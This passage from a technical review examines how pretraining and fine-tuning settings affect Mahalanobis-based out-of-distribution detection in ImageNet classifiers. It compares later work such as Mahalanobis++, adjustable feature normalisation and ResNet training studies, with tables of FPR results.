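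Whether a model needs fine-tuning may depend on which version of Mahalanobis is used. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* found that relative Mahalanobis greatly improved detection for two ImageNet-21k models without fine-tuning, a ViT and the related EVA02. These models sometimes matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts on NINCO. Müller and Hein report only standard Mahalanobis results for their checkpoints before fine-tuning.

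Müller and Hein hypothesise that the recipe works because larger weight decay during supervised pretraining gives the feature space a useful structure, and a small learning rate during fine-tuning preserves more of that structure. They did not test this directly.

The first half of the hypothesis fits the table well. Thirteen pairs of checkpoints differ only in weight decay. In every pair, the checkpoint with the larger weight decay had the lower FPR before fine-tuning, on both NINCO and the unit tests. The average FPR on NINCO was 51.7% with the larger weight decay and 70.2% with the smaller.

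The second half, that the low rate only preserved a structure already there, is less convincing because the checkpoints with the larger weight decay did poorly on the unit tests before fine-tuning, with FPRs of 46.3–92.5%. Low-rate fine-tuning must have changed the features so that Mahalanobis could reject the synthetic images. Larger weight decay may provide a better starting point for that change, but showing this would require measuring the features before and after fine-tuning. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) later examined one property of the features, the length of the feature vectors.

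### Augmentation in the other two groups

Augmentation mattered more for the models trained only on ImageNet-1k. Stronger augmentation raised their accuracy and lowered their FPR on NINCO with both MaxLogit and Mahalanobis. It also improved MaxLogit on the unit tests, but it did not make Mahalanobis reliable there, and some models with strong augmentation failed completely. As with ImageNet-21k, the best Mahalanobis detectors on the unit tests had the larger weight decay and the low fine-tuning rate. The highly accurate models that failed had the smaller weight decay, the high fine-tuning rate, and dropout.

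For the CLIP models, augmentation varied during fine-tuning instead of pretraining. With MaxLogit, every model fine-tuned with strong random distortions did relatively well on the unit tests, although some models with weak distortions also reached an FPR of 0%. Lower learning rates improved the NINCO results of MaxLogit and ReAct, the two best detectors for this group. A low rate can therefore help detectors other than Mahalanobis, although MaxLogit usually did better with the high rate for ImageNet-21k models.

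The augmentation levels in the supervised pool combine image distortions with mixup, so these comparisons cannot separate their effects. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) separated them in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* by training a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, on 200 ImageNet classes and adding one technique at a time. Mixup and label smoothing substantially worsened detection with MaxLogit, while two augmentations that change only the images had little effect. Both harmful techniques lowered the largest logit more for ID images than for OOD images, which brought the two groups closer together. The AUC of a feature-based KNN detector changed by at most one point.

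The harm from mixup seems to conflict with the benefit of strong augmentation for ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k, since the stronger levels include more mixup. Perhaps these ViTs need augmentation to become accurate at all, and the gain in accuracy outweighs the harm. Xiong and colleagues also found that changing weight decay had little effect. But they did not pretrain and then fine-tune their networks, and they used MaxLogit and KNN as the detectors in that comparison, so their result doesn't contradict the pattern Müller and Hein found with Mahalanobis.

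### How far the recipe can be generalised

The contrast between the low and high rates is too large and consistent to be chance, and Müller and Hein report the same trends for the B/32 models. The exact settings are much less certain. Only two weight decays and two fine-tuning rates were tested, and the recipe uses the larger decay and the lower rate. Going further in either direction might work better, or might start to reduce accuracy. Every model also trained for 20,000 fine-tuning steps, so it is unclear whether the high rate would be safe with fewer steps.

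All the models are "base" size, and evidence on larger ones comes from later work. The table includes each combination of settings only once, so the variation between repeated training runs is unknown. That variation matters little for a difference between 0% and 50% on the unit tests, but it could easily change the order of models with NINCO FPRs of 28.5%, 29.4% and 30.1%.

Another weakness of the selection rule is that Müller and Hein did not apply it to new checkpoints. They used the OOD results to identify the group of models that did well, then measured how pretraining accuracy correlated with FPR within that group. A proper test would use the rule to choose a checkpoint and a learning rate before measuring the detector on NINCO and the unit tests.

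## What did later studies confirm, explain or contradict?

Later studies support the 2024 paper's central finding that a classifier's training can determine whether the Mahalanobis method works on it. They also found that some models produce feature vectors of very uneven length, which likely explains this finding. The evidence on CLIP models is mixed. None of these studies isolates the effect of weight decay during pretraining.

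At least two later papers cite the 2024 work. Müller and Hein's own *Mahalanobis++*, presented at ICML 2025, cites it for the uneven results of Mahalanobis across models and for the link between training settings and detection. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, by Denis Janiak and two colleagues at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, cites it as evidence that Mahalanobis detectors remain competitive on modern models. Krumpl and colleagues study a very similar question and use NINCO and the unit tests, but they do not cite the 2024 work.

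### Why Mahalanobis fails on some models

Mahalanobis assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein show that several strong models violate both assumptions. Their main example is SwinV2-B, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has an accuracy of 87.1% but a Mahalanobis FPR of 58.2% on NINCO. A ViT-B/16 from Steiner and colleagues is less accurate, at 84.5%, but has an FPR of 31.3%.

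If features were Gaussian, those of a given class would have nearly equal lengths. For a class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared length of a feature vector $h$ has the following average and variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2 \qquad\qquad \operatorname{Var}\|h\|^2 = \sum_i \left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\lambda_i\mu_i^2\right)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of $\Sigma$, and $\mu_i$ is the component of the mean in that direction. SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, so if the mean were zero and the variance were 1 in every direction, the squared length would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45. The length would be about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

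Müller and Hein sampled from the Gaussians that the Mahalanobis method fits to SwinV2-B and compared the samples' lengths with those of the real training features. The real lengths varied far more, both between and within classes. The classes also differed in how widely their features spread. To measure this, they took the relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, squared it, and averaged over all directions and classes. The results were 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT, which correspond to typical differences of about 51% and 22%.

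A one-dimensional example shows how a shared covariance can lead a detector to accept short feature vectors as in-distribution. Class A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25, and class B has a mean of 20 and a variance of 15.75. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is 8. A feature of 0 has a squared distance from class A of 4/0.25 = 16 using class A's own variance, but only 4/8 = 0.5 using the shared variance. Typical members of class B have a squared distance of about 2 from their own mean under the shared variance, so a threshold that accepts most of them also accepts the feature of 0.

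Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling the features of NINCO images in SwinV2-B while leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. Mahalanobis rejected every NINCO image when they doubled the length of the features, and accepted every one when they halved the length or replaced the features with zeros.

Short feature vectors probably explain many of the unit-test failures. A plain black or single-colour image has little variation, so it often produces small activations in the network and a short feature vector. Müller and Hein found short vectors for the synthetic images in most of the models they examined. However, NINCO photographs often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, so short vectors cannot explain all the errors on NINCO. The poor fit of the shared covariance probably matters there too.

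### Dividing features by their length

The remedy, called Mahalanobis++, is to divide each feature vector by its length, $\hat h = h / \|h\|_2$, before estimating the class means and the covariance. The feature vector of every test image is divided by its length too. This keeps a vector's direction and discards its length, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8).

Müller and Hein tested normalisation on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets, including NINCO. It lowered the mean FPR from 42.5% to 34.9%, and from 53.8% to 42.9% on NINCO alone. It helped 41 of the 44 models. Relative Mahalanobis improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. The other four datasets are less reliable than NINCO because most contain some ID images.

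The gains varied widely between models. In this table, FPR is the mean over the five datasets:

| Model | FPR before | FPR after | Failed unit tests before | Failed unit tests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, ImageNet-21k | 41.6% | 26.7% | 10 | 0 |
| DeiT III-B, ImageNet-21k | 39.8% | 32.5% | 6 | 3 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, then ImageNet-12k | 43.2% | 28.1% | 14 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1k only | 54.2% | 44.6% | 16 | 15 |
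| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% | 17 | 0 |

Of the 39 models for which Müller and Hein give unit-test results, four passed every test before normalisation and 19 did afterwards, so 20 still failed at least one. After normalisation, 17 of the 21 models pretrained on a larger collection passed every test, compared with only two of the 18 trained on ImageNet-1k alone. This agrees with the 2024 finding that few models trained only on ImageNet-1k did well with Mahalanobis on both NINCO and the unit tests.

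*Mahalanobis++* shows that the ImageNet-21k ViTs from Steiner and colleagues, known as "augreg" models after their augmentation and regularisation, already have features close to the assumptions of the Mahalanobis method. The feature lengths vary little and do not correlate with the Mahalanobis score. Müller and Hein leave the cause open. They did not compare models that differ only in weight decay, so the paper does not test the 2024 hypothesis that larger weight decay gives the feature space a useful structure.

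### Two models from the same checkpoint

Stronger evidence on fine-tuning comes from two ViT-B/16 models called "augreg" and "augreg2". According to Müller and Hein, both started from the same ImageNet-21k weights, but their fine-tuning used different learning rates and augmentation.

| | augreg | augreg2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Difference between class variances | 0.05 | 0.14 |
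| Mahalanobis, mean FPR | 25.7% | 54.2% |
| Mahalanobis, FPR on NINCO | 31.3% | 69.8% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis, mean FPR | 28.3% | 38.2% |
| MaxLogit, mean FPR | 34.6% | 47.5% |

Fine-tuning alone can therefore more than double the FPR of Mahalanobis while slightly raising accuracy. This supports the 2024 warning that pretraining accuracy and final accuracy are not enough to choose a model for OOD detection. It also fits the idea that gentle fine-tuning preserves a useful structure, but it can't show whether the learning rate or the augmentation raised the FPR.

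Feature length explains only part of the gap. Normalisation cut augreg2's failed unit tests from 16 to 7, but augreg2 was still about ten points worse than augreg. MaxLogit was also 13 points worse on augreg2, so augreg2's fine-tuning harmed more than just the fit of the Gaussians.

### Larger models

The 2024 pool contained only base-size models, and *Mahalanobis++* adds augreg models of three other sizes. All four were pretrained on ImageNet-21k:

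| Size | Accuracy | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, NINCO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.5% | 58.3% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 61.6% |
| Small | 81.4% | 41.7% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 44.8% |
| Base | 84.5% | 34.6% | 25.7% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| Large | 85.8% | 30.0% | 21.0% | 23.9% | 24.2% |

Every detector in the table improves with model size. On NINCO, the large model with plain Mahalanobis beats the best base-size result from 2024, 28.5%. Normalisation helps the two smaller models but makes the base and large ones almost three points worse. The only other model it harmed was a ResNet-50.

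Müller and Hein use only one model of each size and do not give the models' weight decay or fine-tuning rate. If the tiny and small models were trained with the settings that did badly in 2024, those settings would account for some of the apparent effect of size. They might also explain why the smaller models benefit from normalisation.

In other model families, size seems to help less consistently when features are not normalised. The Mahalanobis FPR fell from 50.2% for the small ImageNet-21k DeiT III model to 34.9% for the large one. But it barely changed between the base and large SwinV2 models (41.6% and 41.8%), and it rose from 25.0% to 27.8% between the base and large ConvNeXt V2 models. After normalisation, the larger model was better in all three families.

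Increasing model size also made little difference without the larger pretraining dataset. For augreg models trained only on ImageNet-1k, the small and base versions had almost the same Mahalanobis FPR, 49.3% and 49.6%. Their accuracies were close too, at 78.8% and 79.2%, so the base model may have had too little data to benefit from its extra parameters.

### CLIP models

In the 2024 experiment, feature-based detectors commonly had FPRs above 90% with CLIP models, and MaxLogit worked best. Janiak and colleagues found the opposite order with a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned only on ImageNet-1k. That model's FPR, averaged over the same five datasets as in *Mahalanobis++*, was 40.2% with Mahalanobis, 55.2% with MSP and 65.3% with MaxLogit.

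The choice of test sets does not explain the disagreement, because the order was the same on NINCO alone, at 47.6%, 59.2% and 79.4%. The models are a more likely cause, since the newer one has smaller patches than the 2024 models, was pretrained on LAION-2B, an open collection of captioned images, and was fine-tuned with a different recipe.

However, the two research groups also got very different results from identical models. The following table compares four checkpoints that appear in both papers, with FPR averaged over the five datasets. The first figure in each cell is from *Mahalanobis++* and the second from *A Geometry-Based View*:

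| Model | Accuracy | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| augreg ViT-B/16 | 84.5% / 78.5% | 34.6% / 40.7% | 25.7% / 35.7% | 28.3% / 38.7% |
| augreg ViT-L/16 | 85.8% / 83.6% | 30.0% / 29.8% | 21.0% / 25.3% | 23.9% / 28.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, then ImageNet-12k | 86.2% / 85.4% | 37.2% / 51.9% | 43.2% / 33.5% | 28.1% / 27.8% |
| EVA02-L | 90.1% / 84.8% | 24.3% / 43.0% | 19.7% / 37.0% | 17.7% / 37.8% |

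For the CLIP model in the table, MaxLogit beats Mahalanobis by 6 points in one paper and loses by 18 in the other. The four models' accuracies are also up to 6 points lower in *A Geometry-Based View*. Perhaps the two groups resized or scaled the images differently. Whatever the cause, the order of detectors for CLIP models seems to depend on the evaluation as well as on the model, so the newer result is weak evidence against the 2024 ranking.

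The FPRs above 90% look more unusual. Neither group found a Mahalanobis FPR close to 90% for a CLIP model, and Bitterwolf and colleagues did not find one in 2023 either.

Müller and Hein suggested in 2024 that training by cosine similarity gives CLIP's feature space a structure that feature-based detectors can't use. The best support comes from the contrastively trained ResNet-50 in *Mahalanobis++*. Contrastive training pulls the representations of matching images together and pushes others apart, comparing them by direction, as CLIP does. With this network, Mahalanobis had an FPR of 95.5%, no better than a random score, and normalisation more than halved that rate.

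But uneven length cannot fully explain the 2024 CLIP results. KNN and Cosine ignore length but still did badly with those models, whereas KNN had an FPR of only 47.0% with the contrastive ResNet. Testing Mahalanobis++ on the CLIP models would show how much of the problem it solves, but they were not among the 44 tested in its paper.

### Adjusting the amount of normalisation

Since full normalisation helps most models but harms some, Janiak and colleagues made it adjustable. They divide a feature vector $z$ by a power of its length, $\phi_\beta(z) = z/\|z\|^\beta$. With $\beta = 0$ the features are unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 4 and 16 are rescaled to lengths 2 and 4, so their lengths still differ, but by less.

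They choose $\beta$ for each model using only ID images. For values between −2 and 2, they multiply the number of directions in which neighbouring feature vectors vary by how steeply the features' within-class variance falls from one principal direction to the next. They pick the most pronounced peak or trough in the resulting curve.

The adjustable version improved only slightly on full normalisation. Across 12 ImageNet classifiers, the mean FPR was 37.2% with plain Mahalanobis, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the adjustable version. Its main advantage may be that it can avoid harm when full normalisation makes detection worse. For the augreg ViT-B/16, full normalisation raised the FPR from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the adjustable version gave 35.8%. For EVA02-L, however, the adjustable version gave 40.2%, worse than either fixed setting.

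*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also extends Mahalanobis++. It adds a term for how much an image's distances to the different classes vary, because an ID image tends to be close to one class and far from all the others.

### Accuracy and detection in ResNets

Krumpl and colleagues provide independent evidence that the training method and the detector have to match. They evaluated 21 detectors on eight test sets, using 56 ResNet-50 models that differ only in how they were trained.

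Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUC was 0.38 up to that point and −0.08 above it. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, produced most of the less accurate models, so the improvement may partly reflect the effects of that method. The decline is too weak to predict how well a particular model will perform at detection.

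The 2024 paper had found a much closer relation between accuracy and MaxLogit's FPR on NINCO for ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1k. The two results are compatible. Many of those ViTs were trained with little augmentation and had low accuracy for their size, so they may lie on the rising part of the curve. Krumpl and colleagues also averaged over many detectors and types of OOD images, and the relation varied greatly between detectors.

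They then estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUC. The kind of OOD image accounted for 34%. The combination of model and detector accounted for 21%, far more than the model or the detector alone. When they left out the test sets most similar to ImageNet, on which all the detectors struggled, the combination's share rose to 33%. This supports the 2024 conclusion that a developer should choose training settings and a detector together.

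Later studies also weaken the case for ReAct as a general compromise. Krumpl and colleagues found that it performed markedly worse with training methods that raised accuracy above the original recipe's. *Mahalanobis++* reports an extreme case, in which ReAct had a mean FPR above 99% with each of three ResNets trained with a newer recipe.
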